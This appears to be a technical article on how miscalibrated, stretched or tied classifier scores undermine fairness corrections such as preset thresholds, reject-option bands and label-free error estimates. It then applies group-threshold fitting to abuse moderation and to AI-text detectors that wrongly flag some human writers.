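With calibrated scores, a developer can predict the effect of lowering B's threshold to 0.35, because 40 percent of the posts that score 0.4 are abusive. Stretching the scores keeps the posts in the same order, but the developer can no longer calculate the effect from the scores. Multiplying all log-odds by 5 moves the example's five scores to 0.00002, 0.001, 0.116, 0.884 and 0.99998. Lowering B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 then changes no decisions, because no post scores between 0.116 and 0.884. B's true positive rate stays at 58.1 percent instead of rising to 71.0 percent. To flag the 100 posts that used to score 0.4, the developer needs a threshold near 0.1.

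### Preset thresholds and offsets

An offset on the score fails in the same way. Adding 0.15 raises 0.116 to 0.266, which is still below 0.5. The offset would have to be at least 0.384 for the score to reach 0.5.

Offsets on the log-odds also lose most of their force. Suppose the developer adds ln 2, or 0.69, to B's log-odds, which doubles the odds of abuse. With calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier then flags every post whose probability of being abusive is at least 1/3. With stretched scores it flags a post when

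5z + ln 2 ≥ 0, or z ≥ −0.139,

where z stands for the true log-odds. This corresponds to a probability of 0.465, so the posts at 0.4 stay unflagged. In general, if training has multiplied the log-odds by k, an offset of c works like an offset of c/k on calibrated scores. To get the original effect, the developer would have to add 5 ln 2, which multiplies the odds by 32.

The same arithmetic applies to any rule a developer chooses without using labelled data. The table shows the lowest true probability of abuse at which each rule flags a post.

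| Rule | Calibrated scores | Stretched scores |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.35 | 0.350 | 0.469 |
| Add ln 2 to the log-odds, threshold of 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.465 |
| Threshold of 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.569 |
| Subtract 2.20 from the log-odds, threshold of 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.608 |

Stretching pulls all of these cut-offs towards 0.5. The third rule is best when a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. On stretched scores it also flags the posts whose true probability is 0.6, which in language A raises the total loss from 340 to 540, counting each miss as 1. The fourth rule corrects for a fall in the base rate from 50 to 10 percent, but on stretched scores it corrects only for a fall to 39 percent.

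### Reject-option classification

Some fairness methods change decisions only where the classifier is unsure. *Reject-option classification*, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes it, gives the disadvantaged group favourable outcomes and the other group unfavourable ones within a band around the decision boundary.

*Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control* (Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues, 2017) justifies this with a model of how discrimination arises. A decision maker scores each person on merit, then adds or subtracts a constant because of the person's group. The constant changes the outcome only for people whose merit score is close to the boundary, so those are the decisions to revise.

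In the two-language example, being flagged is the unfavourable outcome, and A's posts are flagged more often. Suppose the developer revises all decisions with a confidence below 0.7, meaning scores between 0.3 and 0.7. With calibrated scores, this band contains 400 posts in A, which the method passes, and 250 in B, which it flags. The share of posts flagged falls from 40 to 20 percent in A and rises from 25 to 35 percent in B. This reverses the 15-point gap instead of closing it. A narrower band would not help, because the posts at 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from 0.5 and enter the band together.

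With stretched scores, every post has a confidence of at least 0.884, so the band is empty and the method changes nothing. A developer who saw no effect might conclude that the classifier has no borderline cases, although 650 of the 2,000 posts have a true probability of 0.4 or 0.6. With tied scores, every confidence is 1, so the band contains all the posts if it includes 1 and none otherwise.

Stretching the scores also undermines the method's model of bias. If a biased decision maker adds 0.15 to a true probability of 0.4, the stretched score rises from 0.116 to 0.732, but adding 0.15 to a true probability of 0.1 raises it only from 0.00002 to 0.004. A constant bias in the true probabilities therefore varies widely in the stretched scores, and no single band width matches it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Reject Option Classification* lists poor calibration among the method's limitations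 because it can produce the wrong band. It also warns that the method cannot address bias in confident predictions, and nearly all predictions look confident when scores are saturated.

There are two ways to keep the idea and avoid the empty band. One, also proposed by Kamiran and colleagues, is to train several classifiers and revise the cases on which they disagree. Stretching leaves each classifier's decision at 0.5 unchanged, so it does not affect which posts they disagree about. The other is to search for the band on labelled data, as the open-source fairness library AIF360 does. By default it tries 100 midpoints with 50 widths each. Among the bands that keep the fairness gap within 0.05, it chooses the one with the highest average of the true positive and true negative rates. Such a search can work on the stretched example, because a band from 0.1 to 0.5 gives A a threshold of 0.5 and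 B a threshold of 0.1, which flag the same posts as 0.5 and 0.35 did on calibrated scores.

### Error rates calculated from the scores

A developer without labels might try to estimate error rates from the scores themselves. Because calibrated scores add up to the expected number of abusive posts, the formula for a threshold t is

estimated TPR = (sum of all scores ≥ t) / (sum of all scores).

On the stretched scores with a threshold of 0.5, this gives:

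- Language A: (200 × 0.8836 + 200 × 0.99998) / 400.2 = 376.7 / 400.2 = 0.941
- Language B: (150 × 0.8836 + 100 × 0.99998) / 244.4 = 232.5 / 244.4 = 0.951

The actual rates are 0.682 in language A and 0.581 in language B. Both estimates are far too high, and they put B one point ahead when it is really ten points behind. The same method estimates false positive rates of 3.9 percent in A and 2.3 percent in B, when they are really 17.9 and 10.1 percent. A developer who relied on these estimates would conclude that the classifier almost satisfies equal opportunity.

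Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, studied a similar error for statistical parity. They distinguish fairness according to a model's own probabilities from fairness in the resulting decisions, and give two reasons why these differ. The model's probabilities may be wrong, and even with perfectly calibrated scores, classifiers usually choose the more probable label every time instead of choosing each label as often as its probability implies. In language A, the calibrated scores average 0.44, but a threshold of 0.5 flags 40 percent of the posts. Equalising average scores therefore does not equalise the share of posts flagged.

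Kamishima and colleagues tested this by setting the parameters of two fairness methods, one of them reject-option classification, so that the actual decisions were independent of the group. This made both methods much fairer. A developer can apply this remedy for statistical parity without labels, by counting how many posts the classifier flags in each group. Measuring true and false positive rates requires labels, or scores that can stand in for them.

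#### A correction in the wrong direction

Xian and Zhao's optimal fair rule uses scores in place of labels in this way. Their algorithm fits its weights on unlabelled texts. Under equal opportunity, it treats each score as the probability that the post is abusive and belongs to the group.

On the stretched scores, the algorithm would therefore try to remove B's apparent lead of one point. The least harmful way, judged by the scores, is to leave unflagged about 2 percent of the B posts that score 0.884. This lowers B's actual true positive rate from 58.1 to 57.5 percent and widens the real gap from 10.1 to 10.7 points. The damage is small here, but the correction goes in the wrong direction, and the developer would see an exact match between the languages.

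### Tied scores

Tied scores limit what any threshold can achieve, with or without labels. When the only scores are 0 and 1, 750 posts in B share a score of 0, and 130 of them are abusive. To match A's true positive rate of 68.2 percent, the classifier must catch another 31.4 of these 130. Because the abusive posts have the same score as the rest, it has to flag 24 percent of all 750 at random.

| Raising B's TPR to 68.2% | Calibrated scores | Tied scores |
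|---|---|---|
| Additional posts flagged | 78 | 181 |
| Abusive posts among them | 31 | 31 |
| Harmless posts among them | 47 | 150 |
| B's false positive rate afterwards | 17.0% | 31.8% |

Both corrections satisfy equal opportunity exactly. But with tied scores, B's false positive rate triples from 10.1 percent, to well above A's 17.9 percent. A developer who checked only the true positive rates would miss this increase.

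Ties also make it more attractive to equalise the rates by catching less abuse. Leaving 15 percent of A's posts with a score of 1 unflagged would bring A down to B's rate and add 30 errors, while raising B's rate instead would add 118. With calibrated scores, the two options add nearly the same number of errors. With tied scores, an optimiser will lower A's rate unless the developer counts a miss as at least 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. The user guide for Fairlearn, another open-source library of fairness methods, warns about such "leveling down", which makes one group worse off without helping the other.

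Under equalized odds, the classifier has to make some decisions at random in both languages. The lowest-error solution flags 89 percent of A's posts scored 1. For B, it flags all posts scored 1 and 6 percent of those scored 0. Both languages then have a true positive rate of 60.8 percent and a false positive rate of 15.9 percent. This adds 53 errors, compared with 22 when B matches A on calibrated scores.

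Nachum and Jiang (2019), in *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*, object that random decisions are either capricious or exploitable. Chance determines the outcome if each person gets only one decision, while people who can try again can keep trying until they succeed. On a moderation platform, someone could keep reposting an abusive post until it got through. A few random decisions close to a threshold might be tolerable, but with tied scores, three quarters of all posts in B are decided at random.

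Ties also break the method by Canetti and colleagues that sends some posts to human moderators so that the remaining scores have the same distribution in both groups. The method can still work on stretched scores if both groups' scores are distorted in the same way, because equal scores still mean equal risk. With tied scores, matching the distributions leaves 600 posts at 0 and 250 at 1 in each language. But 23 percent of the zeros in A are abusive, compared with 17 percent in B, and the share among the ones also differs. The true positive rates of the remaining decisions are therefore no longer equal, at 57 percent in A and 63 percent in B.

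### Why fitted thresholds survive stretching

None of the failures on stretched scores would trouble a developer who has labelled texts from each group and fits the thresholds to them. Let φ be any strictly increasing function, such as the one that turns calibrated scores into stretched ones. Then

φ(s) ≥ φ(t) exactly when s ≥ t.

For every threshold t on the old scores, the threshold φ(t) on the new scores flags the same posts. Each group's ROC curve therefore stays the same, and the method by Hardt and colleagues reaches the same decisions on stretched scores as on calibrated ones. Where no threshold fits exactly, the method flags some posts at random, and the share it flags this way is also the same.

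The argument holds even if the distortion differs between groups. Suppose training stretched the scores in A by a factor of 2 and those in B by a factor of 5, and also shifted B's upwards. A common threshold would then treat equally risky posts from the two groups differently. Fitted group thresholds would compensate for both distortions, because each group's curve depends only on the order of posts within that group. They would therefore remedy miscalibration as well as serve as a fairness correction.

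Fairlearn's threshold optimiser follows this principle closely by taking its candidate thresholds from the data, so m different scores in a group give m + 1 ways to divide its texts. The optimiser also searches a grid of 1,000 points by default, but according to Fairlearn's reference documentation, these are values of the fairness measure, such as the true positive rate, rather than scores. It accepts unbounded outputs too, so a developer can pass it the log-odds to avoid rounding near 1. Nachum and Jiang describe a threshold by the share of a group that it selects, which makes the scale of the scores irrelevant.

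#### Sampling error

One might still expect fitted thresholds to be unreliable where scores crowd together, since a tiny error in the threshold then moves many posts across it. But crowding also makes the threshold easier to locate, and the two effects cancel. Suppose a developer fits a threshold on m abusive posts to reach a true positive rate of q, and the density of abusive posts' scores at the threshold is f. For large samples, the standard error of the threshold is approximately

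√(q(1 − q)/m) / f.

A small change in the threshold changes the true positive rate by f times as much, where f is the density of abusive posts' scores at the threshold. Multiplying the threshold's standard error by f therefore gives the standard error of the true positive rate, √(q(1 − q)/m), which depends on the target rate q and the number of labelled abusive posts m. For a target of 68.2 percent, this standard error is 2.6 points with 310 abusive posts and 8.4 points with 31, however much the scores have been stretched.

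The proven guarantees for such methods have the same property. Xian and colleagues bound how far the gap in flagging rates on new data can exceed the gap that the developer allowed. For continuous scores, their bound depends on the numbers of classes and groups and on the size of each group's sample, but not on the scale of the scores. Their bound for scores with a limited number of values grows with that number, so tied scores tighten it. Ties make the best possible correction worse without making it harder to estimate.

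Jang, Shi and Wang (2021), in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, fit group thresholds on the log-odds. Their method, GSTAR, estimates how the log-odds are distributed among the positive and negative cases of each group, calculates the error rates at every pair of thresholds, and minimises a weighted sum of squared error and squared unfairness. They also prove a bound on the difference in false positive rates that remains when the true positive rates are equal:

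u₀ + C × u₁

Here u₀ and u₁ are upper limits on the difference between the groups' cumulative distributions, for negatives and positives respectively. The constant C is the highest density in one distribution times a limit on how steeply the inverse of another can rise. Multiplying all log-odds by 5 divides the density by 5 and multiplies the steepness by 5, so C doesn't change. Tied scores violate the theorem's assumptions because the density at a tie is infinite.

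#### Where order is not enough

The invariance argument shows only that stretching the scores does no additional harm. If the original scores rank people in the wrong order, fitted thresholds preserve that error. Nachum and Jiang construct a case with two groups under statistical parity. In the first group, 60 percent of the people with scores below 0.5 are positive, none of those between 0.5 and 0.75 are, and everyone above 0.75 is.

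They then vary how large a gap in selection rates the developer allows. If the rates must be equal, the best threshold for the first group is 0.25, so someone with a score of 0.24 is not selected. With an allowed gap of 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.23 and that person is selected. With a gap of 0.5, it rises to 0.75 and the person is not selected. People would reasonably expect that gradually relaxing the fairness requirement would change their outcome in one direction only. Nachum and Jiang prove that outcomes do change this way if the scores equal the true probabilities and the classifier may make random decisions.

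### What fitting on labels leaves broken

A fitted threshold can still fail when the software searches too coarsely. By default, scikit-learn's *sklearn.model_selection.TunedThresholdClassifierCV*, which fits a single threshold on labelled data, tries 100 thresholds. If these are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the last two are 0.990 and 1. On the stretched scale, 0.990 corresponds to a true probability of 0.71, so the search cannot place a cut-off between true probabilities of 0.71 and 1. The developer can avoid this by supplying a list of thresholds or by having the tool use the classifier's unbounded outputs.

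AIF360's default grid for reject-option classification has a similar limit. The midpoint of the band cannot exceed 0.99, so the search cannot set both groups' thresholds above 0.99. On the stretched scale, this excludes every correction in which both thresholds correspond to true probabilities above about 0.715. A platform that removes posts only when it is fairly sure would need thresholds that high.

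Rounding can ruin a threshold even if the search found a good one. A threshold at a true probability of 0.92 corresponds to a stretched score of 0.999995. If a developer saves this score to four decimals in a settings file, it becomes 1.0000, and the classifier flags nothing because no stretched score in the example reaches 1.

Fitting the thresholds also doesn't fix estimates of how many errors a correction will add. Flagging B's 100 posts with a true probability of 0.4 adds a net 20 errors. Their stretched score of 0.116 implies 88 false alarms and 12 prevented misses, a net 77 errors. The developer might reject the correction because it appears to add almost four times as many errors as it does. The developer can avoid this by counting errors on the labelled posts instead of estimating them from the scores.

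A correction also works only for the threshold it was fitted to. Xian and Zhao note that changing the threshold after deployment, for example to flag fewer posts overall, requires fitting the correction again. This is true of calibrated scores too, but stretched scores can make the effect hard to foresee. Suppose the developer adds 3.1 to B's stretched log-odds, which works well at a threshold of 0.5, and later raises the common threshold to 0.8. The same posts in A are still flagged, but the 100 posts in B that the offset had raised above the threshold fall below it again, which undoes the whole correction.

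### How much harm can bad scores do?

Xian and Zhao give upper limits on the damage from inaccurate scores. One limit concerns the predicted risk r(x, y) of giving text x the label y. If the classifier uses an estimate r̂ and group membership is known, then under statistical parity

additional error rate ≤ ε_r = E[ Σ_y |r̂(x, y) − r(x, y)| ],

where E stands for the average over all texts. The additional errors are those beyond the fewest possible for a fair classifier. Fairness itself is safe, because checking for equal flagging rates requires only the groups and the decisions. Xian and colleagues had earlier proved the same limit for statistical parity and noted that it also works with the calibrated scores in place of the true probabilities.

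For two labels, ε_r is twice the average distance between a score and the true probability. For the stretched scores, ε_r is 0.36. The lowest possible error rate under statistical parity is 23.5 percent in the example, and the theorem allows it to rise to 60 percent, but it doesn't rise at all. The rule still closes the gap by changing decisions on posts with true probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, where a change adds the least error. The limit is loose because it depends on how far the scores are from the true probabilities, but not on whether they have kept their order. A large ε_r is therefore a reason to check the decisions, but doesn't by itself prove harm.

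The other limit covers errors in the group predictor g(x, k), the probability that text x belongs to group k. Under equal opportunity, a group is one language's abusive posts, so bad scores cause errors here even when the language of every post is known. The relevant quantity is

ε_g = max_k E| ĝ(x, k)/E[ĝ(x, k)] − g(x, k)/E[g(x, k)] |.

The error term ε_g measures the mismatch between where the scores place a group's abusive posts and where those posts really are. If the developer allows a gap of α between the groups, the actual gap can be as large as α + ε_g. For the stretched scores, ε_g is 0.74, mostly because they place nearly all of B's abuse at the top two levels. The theorem therefore allows a gap of 74 points, while the wrong-way correction produced a gap of 10.7 points.

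Errors in the group predictor can also cost accuracy. With an accurate r, the additional risk is at most

2 × (highest possible risk) × ε_g / (α + ε_g),

with 1 − α in place of the fraction if that is smaller. For ε_g = 0.01, the fraction is 0.09 when α is 0.1 and 0.5 when α is 0.01. Strict fairness requirements are therefore much more sensitive to small errors in the predictor. Xian and Zhao show that this is more than an artefact of the proof by constructing cases that reach the limit up to a constant factor.

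They also prove that a weaker condition is enough for exact fairness. The group predictor can be wrong about individual texts as long as it is right on average among texts with the same predictions. In their experiments, calibrating the predictions first often made the resulting classifier fairer, more accurate or both, but not consistently across datasets, models and fairness criteria.

#### Noise as a tie-breaker

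Xian and Zhao's rule breaks ties by adding random noise to each label's risk, drawn separately and uniformly from −σ to σ. In their experiments, σ was 0.0001 times the average across texts of the highest label risk. The noise raises the error rate by at most σ times half the number of labels, which for two labels is at most one extra error per 10,000 texts. Xian and colleagues smooth tied scores with noise in the same way.

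This guarantee covers only the effect of the noise, not the effect of the ties. In the tied example, the rule would still have to choose among B's 750 posts at random. The guarantee also assumes that the risks are accurate. Suppose that some posts have a calibrated score of 0.9 and others 0.95. Noise of 0.0001 could never change their order. After stretching, their scores differ by less than 0.00002, so the same noise shuffles them almost completely. Noise meant to break ties can therefore, in effect, create new ones when it is added to stretched scores. Adding it to recalibrated scores would avoid this.

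### What each method needs

The table sorts the methods by the weakest property of the scores that is enough for each method to work as intended. "Order" means the order of texts within each group. The last column assumes that the scores are stretched in the same way in both groups.

| Method | Requirement | Result on stretched scores |
|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds or offsets fitted on labelled texts | Order | Same decisions, if the search and number format are fine enough |
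| Flagging the same top share of each group | Order | Same decisions |
| Reject-option band fitted on labelled texts | Order | Same decisions possible, within the limits of the grid |
| One common threshold calculated from error costs | Calibration | Effective cut-off too close to 0.5 |
| Base-rate correction for the whole population | Calibration | Correction too small |
| Group threshold or offset chosen in advance | Calibration within groups | Little or no effect |
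| Reject-option band of preset width | Calibration within groups | Few or no cases in the band |
| Error rates estimated without labels | Calibration within groups | Rates wrong, possibly in the wrong order |
| Xian and Zhao's rule for statistical parity, groups known | Calibration within groups for fewest errors, none for parity | Parity holds, cost estimates wrong |
| Xian and Zhao's rule for equal opportunity, fitted without labels | Calibration within groups | Can widen the gap |
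| Deferral to equalise the remaining error rates | Calibration within groups, or equal scores meaning equal risk | Still works |

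## Group thresholds tried on AI-text detectors and moderation classifiers

Fitting a separate threshold to each group only requires scores that rank the texts within each group correctly. Researchers have tried group thresholds on AI-text detectors, which score how likely a text is to come from a language model. A university may treat a high score as evidence of cheating, so a false positive can lead it to accuse an honest student.

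### Which writers detectors wrongly flag

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, cites a 2023 study in which seven detectors misclassified 61.3 percent of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, compared 41 groups using over 200,000 human texts, each paired with an AI version. They ran four detectors at their default thresholds. The table shows the percentage of human texts that each detector wrongly flagged. These percentages are correct only if "recall" in their results means the share of human texts recognised as human, which fits their discussion.

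| Human texts | Desklib | E5-small | RADAR | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 23 | 80 | 37 | 83 |
| Essays by other students | 15 | 76 | 35 | 77 |
| African American Vernacular English | 80 | 29 | 48 | 2 |
| Singaporean English | 74 | 65 | 75 | 2 |
| Standard American English | 65 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| Gen Z slang | 88 | 96 | 96 | 1 |
| The same sentences in standard English | 59 | 45 | 70 | 3 |

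English learners do worse than other students with every detector, but only by 2 to 8 points. The differences between kinds of text are much larger, and length may explain part of them, since the dialect and slang samples are mostly short messages and single sentences. ZipPy's low numbers for those samples aren't evidence of fairness, because its precision there is about 0.5, which means it passed nearly all of the AI versions too.

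*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) finds the most serious problem in formal prose by native speakers. At a threshold that caught 90 percent of familiar AI text, one detector wrongly flagged 8 percent of formal student essays but only about 0.1 percent of texts by English learners or in African American English. The choice of threshold may explain much of the disagreement with Basu and colleagues. Smirnov's detector flagged 46.5 percent of texts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, at its default threshold and none at the stricter one.

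### How FairOPT fits its thresholds

*Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes Panizo and colleagues, 2025) proposes FairOPT, which gives each group of texts its own threshold. The version revised in February 2026 uses 19,117 texts for training and 4,779 for testing, with nine detectors. The finest grouping combines three lengths, five writing styles, two levels of formality and two kinds of sentiment into 60 groups. The styles are personality traits, such as openness, that another model infers from the text, so the texts in a group are similar but don't necessarily come from similar people.

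FairOPT starts every group at the same threshold, for example 0.5, and repeatedly adjusts each group's threshold θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −accuracy(θ) + κ × max(0, β − F1(θ)).

The second term penalises an F1 below a minimum β. Jung and colleagues set β to 0.25 and the penalty weight κ to 20. After each round, the algorithm checks whether the gaps between groups are within a limit, which they set at 0.2.

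The loss does not compare groups. Each threshold moves towards the best accuracy for its own group, and fairness affects only the stopping point. The most accurate thresholds may give the groups different error rates, so the adjustments could widen the gaps between them. By contrast, the GSTAR method of Jang and colleagues includes unfairness in its loss.

Saturated scores cause a further problem for the way FairOPT chooses its adjustments. It estimates the slope of the loss from two nearby thresholds,

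slope ≈ [L(θ + δ) − L(θ − δ)] / 2δ,

and subtracts 0.001 times the slope from θ. But accuracy and F1 change only when the threshold passes a text's score. If no text in the group scores between θ − δ and θ + δ, the slope is zero and the threshold stays put. In language B of the two-language example, a threshold starting at 0.5 moves only if δ is at least 0.1 with calibrated scores, or about 0.38 with stretched ones.

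The threshold moves slowly where there are only a few scores. With 60 groups, each group has about 319 training texts. If δ is 0.01 and the texts in the window favour a higher threshold by a net count of one, each update raises the threshold by about 0.00016, so moving from 0.5 to 0.97 takes about 3,000 updates. Near 1, the same window is too coarse, because scores of 0.975 and 0.995 are 1.6 apart in log-odds.

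*Predict Responsibly* (2017), which studies models that pass some decisions to a person, draws 1,000 combinations of group thresholds from the scores in the training data instead of using slopes. It therefore tries more thresholds where scores are dense. This sampling was faster and more effective than slope-based methods, which seemed to face many local minima, thresholds that are better than their neighbours but not necessarily the best overall. GSTAR uses slopes but first fits a smooth curve to each group's scores, so the estimated loss can have a slope even where no text's score falls.

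### Thresholds close to 1

With 15 groups defined by length and style, FairOPT's thresholds all lie between 0.9698 and 0.9983. This range is less than 0.03 wide in probability but 2.9 wide in log-odds (3.5 to 6.4), so the strictest threshold requires odds 18 times as high as the most lenient one. With 60 groups, the thresholds range from 0.9360 to 0.9972, which is 3.2 in log-odds.

These thresholds suggest that the scores are too high. Accuracy counts false alarms and misses equally, so with calibrated scores the best threshold for accuracy would be 0.5 in every group. The F1 term could only lower it. If FairOPT found roughly the best thresholds, texts scoring between 0.5 and 0.97 must have been mostly human-written.

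That the scores are also saturated is a further inference, which the paper's results allow us to check. F1 equals 1 minus the number of errors divided by the number of flagged texts plus the number of AI texts. Rearranging gives

share flagged = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1) − share of AI texts.

The table applies this to texts from MAGE, one of the three data sources. Under FairOPT, the detector E5LoRA caught none of the AI texts in MAGE and had an accuracy of 0.49, so presumably about 51 percent of the texts were AI-written. The estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over several results. "Gap" is the reported discrepancy between groups.

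| Detector (MAGE) | Gap at 0.5 | Gap with FairOPT | F1 at 0.5 | F1 with FairOPT | Flagged at 0.5 | Flagged with FairOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeskLib | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 57% | 41% |
| FastDetectGPT | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 57% | 34% |
| RADAR | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 51% | 27% |
| SimpleAI | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 43% | 32% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 33% | 19% |
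| RoBERTa-large | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 17% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 18% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 8% | 2% |
| E5LoRA | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 21% | 0% |

For DeskLib and SimpleAI, about three quarters of the texts that score above 0.5 also clear FairOPT's thresholds. If those are the published thresholds, the texts that clear them all score in the top 6 percent of the scale, which supports the inference that these detectors' scores are saturated. RoBERTa-large is an exception, since only about a tenth of its scores above 0.5 are that high.

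### Smaller gaps through fewer flags

Jung and colleagues report that FairOPT reduces disparity by 27.4 percent on average. The average gap fell from 0.887 to 0.613, a drop of 27.4 percentage points, or 31 percent. The reduction was smaller in the results by data source, from 0.551 to 0.436. Large gaps remained, including 0.43 in the false positive rate and 0.68 in the share of texts flagged.

Much of the reduction in the gaps comes from flagging fewer texts. On MAGE, the average share of texts flagged fell from 34 to 18 percent. Across all three data sources, RoBERTa-large, E5LoRA and the two GPT models account for 80 percent of the total reduction. With FairOPT's thresholds, each of these four detectors caught less than 4 percent of AI texts. For the other five detectors, the gap shrank by only 0.04 on average.

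Raising a common threshold can shrink gaps in the same way. In the two-language example, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 for both languages narrows the gap in flagging rates from 15 to 10 points and the gap in false positive rates from 7.7 to 2.1 points, but the classifier catches less abuse. Jung and colleagues compare FairOPT with a threshold of 0.5 and with a single threshold chosen from the ROC curve, but the latter gave a higher average F1 than 0.5. Comparing FairOPT with a single threshold near 0.98 would be more informative, because it would separate the effect of group thresholds from the effect of flagging less.

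Average accuracy barely changed, from 0.638 with a threshold of 0.5 to 0.634 with FairOPT, but F1 fell for every detector on every data source, from an average of 0.51 to 0.39. E5LoRA, for which the paper reports the largest gain, had an accuracy of 0.28 on MAGE at the 0.5 threshold, so reversing all its decisions would have made it right 72 percent of the time. Either its scores ranked human texts above AI texts, or the software read the probability of the wrong class. FairOPT raised its accuracy to 0.49 by making it flag almost no texts. In the average, that increase offset losses elsewhere, such as RADAR's fall from 0.75 to 0.62.

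Another table in the paper lists accuracies between 0.887 and 0.904, which cannot be the same average. They may be for DeskLib alone, since it is the only detector with accuracies in that range in the detailed results.

#### Thresholds borrowed from another detector

In the 2025 version, Jung and colleagues fitted the thresholds on scores from RoBERTa-large and applied them to that detector and three others. The revised results suggest that they again transferred thresholds between detectors, though probably not from RoBERTa-large. Its F1 fell from 0.43 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.07 with FairOPT, and an algorithm that penalises any F1 below 0.25 is unlikely to have chosen such thresholds using that detector's own scores.

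Thresholds still work on stretched scores only if the developer fits them to the scores they will be applied to. The same score can mean different things in different detectors. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, outputs its probability as a written number, and models that do this tend to produce a few round values. If it rarely outputs anything above 0.95, a threshold of 0.97 will flag almost nothing.

#### Eighty texts per group

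With 60 groups, the test set contains about 80 texts per group. Even if a detector's true flag rate were 50 percent in every group, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically differ by about 26 points. For a true false positive rate of 10 percent and 40 human texts per group, the expected gap is about 20 points. Unequal group sizes make such chance gaps larger. Many perfectly fair detectors would therefore exceed a limit of 0.2 on test data.

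The E5LoRA results suggest that some groups are so small that they distort the measured gap. On MAGE, its gap with FairOPT averages 0.3571, with a standard deviation of 0.2440, exactly what seven results would give if five were 0.5 and two were 0. A detector that flags nothing would also have a gap of 0, because it treats every group alike. The figures for the other data sources fit the same pattern, with five of six results at 0.5 in one and three of seven in the other.

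One possible explanation is that Jung and colleagues' first version used the balanced error rate, which is the average of the false positive rate and the miss rate. A detector that flags nothing has a balanced error rate of 0.5 in any group with both human and AI texts. But if a group contains only human texts, it has no miss rate, and software that counts the missing value as 0 gives the group a balanced error rate of 0. The gap of 0.5 would then show only that some group contained no AI texts.

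### When formal prose outscores AI text

Smirnov's main experiments use a version of the language model ELECTRA trained to separate human from AI text. This detector gave the median formal essay by a native speaker a score of 0.995, while a sample of 90 AI texts with unusually unpredictable wording scored around 0.105. Better-fitted thresholds would not solve this problem, because the detector rated the typical human essay as more likely to be AI-written than these AI texts.

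Some of the harm depends only on the threshold. When Smirnov set the threshold for a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector flagged 40 percent of the formal essays. With the same scores but a threshold that caught 90 percent of AI text from familiar sources, it flagged 5.5 percent of those essays.

The stricter threshold fails on AI text from models not in the training data, because many of those texts score lower. To catch 90 percent of the AI text from these models, the detector had to flag 69 percent of formal human writing from other collections. Similar detectors flagged 76 percent when built on RoBERTa and 45 percent when built on DeBERTa.

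The detector ranks some formal essays above AI texts, and recalibration would not change that order. It could lower an essay's score from 0.995 to 0.6, but every AI text ranked below that essay would then score no higher than 0.6. A separate threshold for formal prose would not change the ranking either. As an illustration, if the log-odds of the formal essays and of the new AI texts follow normal curves of equal width, flagging 69 percent of the essays and 90 percent of the AI texts implies an AUC of only 0.71. A special threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of formal essays would then catch about 20 percent of the AI texts.

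Smirnov traces the wrong order to what the detector measures. Language models tend to produce predictable text, and careful formal writers do too. The best possible ranking would use the likelihood ratio

P(text | AI) / P(text | human),

which is high only if a text is more typical of AI than of people. A score based on predictability alone roughly keeps the numerator and drops the denominator. No increasing function of the score can put the denominator back, since two texts with the same predictability may have very different likelihood ratios. When Smirnov gradually restored a denominator in one family of scores, the excess flagging of formal prose disappeared, but these scores were worse at recognising AI text from new sources.

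A new threshold can reduce some over-flagging. A detector built on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 flagged 61 percent of *New York Times* articles as AI-written at its default threshold. But it usually scored AI text higher than those articles (AUC 0.94), so a new threshold reduced the rate to 16 percent while still catching 90 percent of AI text.

A high AUC does not guarantee a usable threshold. In one published detector, the scores of news articles and AI texts clustered at the top of the scale. The AUC was 0.955, but a threshold that flagged only 1 percent of the articles caught no AI text. Smirnov raised the share caught to 90.4 percent by altering the detector's internal representation of the texts. The representation therefore contained information for distinguishing the two that was missing from the final score. The change did not improve the ranking of AI text from new sources.

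#### What group labels can and cannot fix

Smirnov proves that no rule based only on the score can equalise false positive rates between formal and informal writers while catching a fixed share of AI text, unless it flags at random. The proof assumes that a human text's score depends only on how typical the writing is, which Smirnov acknowledges is not true of the 8-billion-parameter detector. The proof does not cover group thresholds, because they also use the writer's group. They can equalise the false positive rates, but the detector then misses more AI text in the formal group.

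Garland derives a limit on this trade-off that applies to any detector that judges a single text. For any group of writers,

false positive rate ≥ true positive rate − D.

Here D is the total variation distance between the group's writing and AI text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of texts. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so the share of AI text it catches can exceed the share of the group's texts it wrongly flags by at most D. If D is 0.3, a detector that catches 80 percent of AI text must wrongly flag at least half of the group's texts, regardless of calibration or group thresholds. Smirnov's version of the limit measures D on the detector's score alone. That distance can't be larger than the distance between the texts themselves, and it may be smaller because a score can discard useful information, so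 a better detector might still help.

The limit is hard to apply because nobody knows D. Garland suggests training a classifier to separate a group's texts from AI texts. If the classifier is right with probability a on a balanced sample, D is at least 2a − 1. But low accuracy doesn't show that D is small, since a better classifier might separate the texts.

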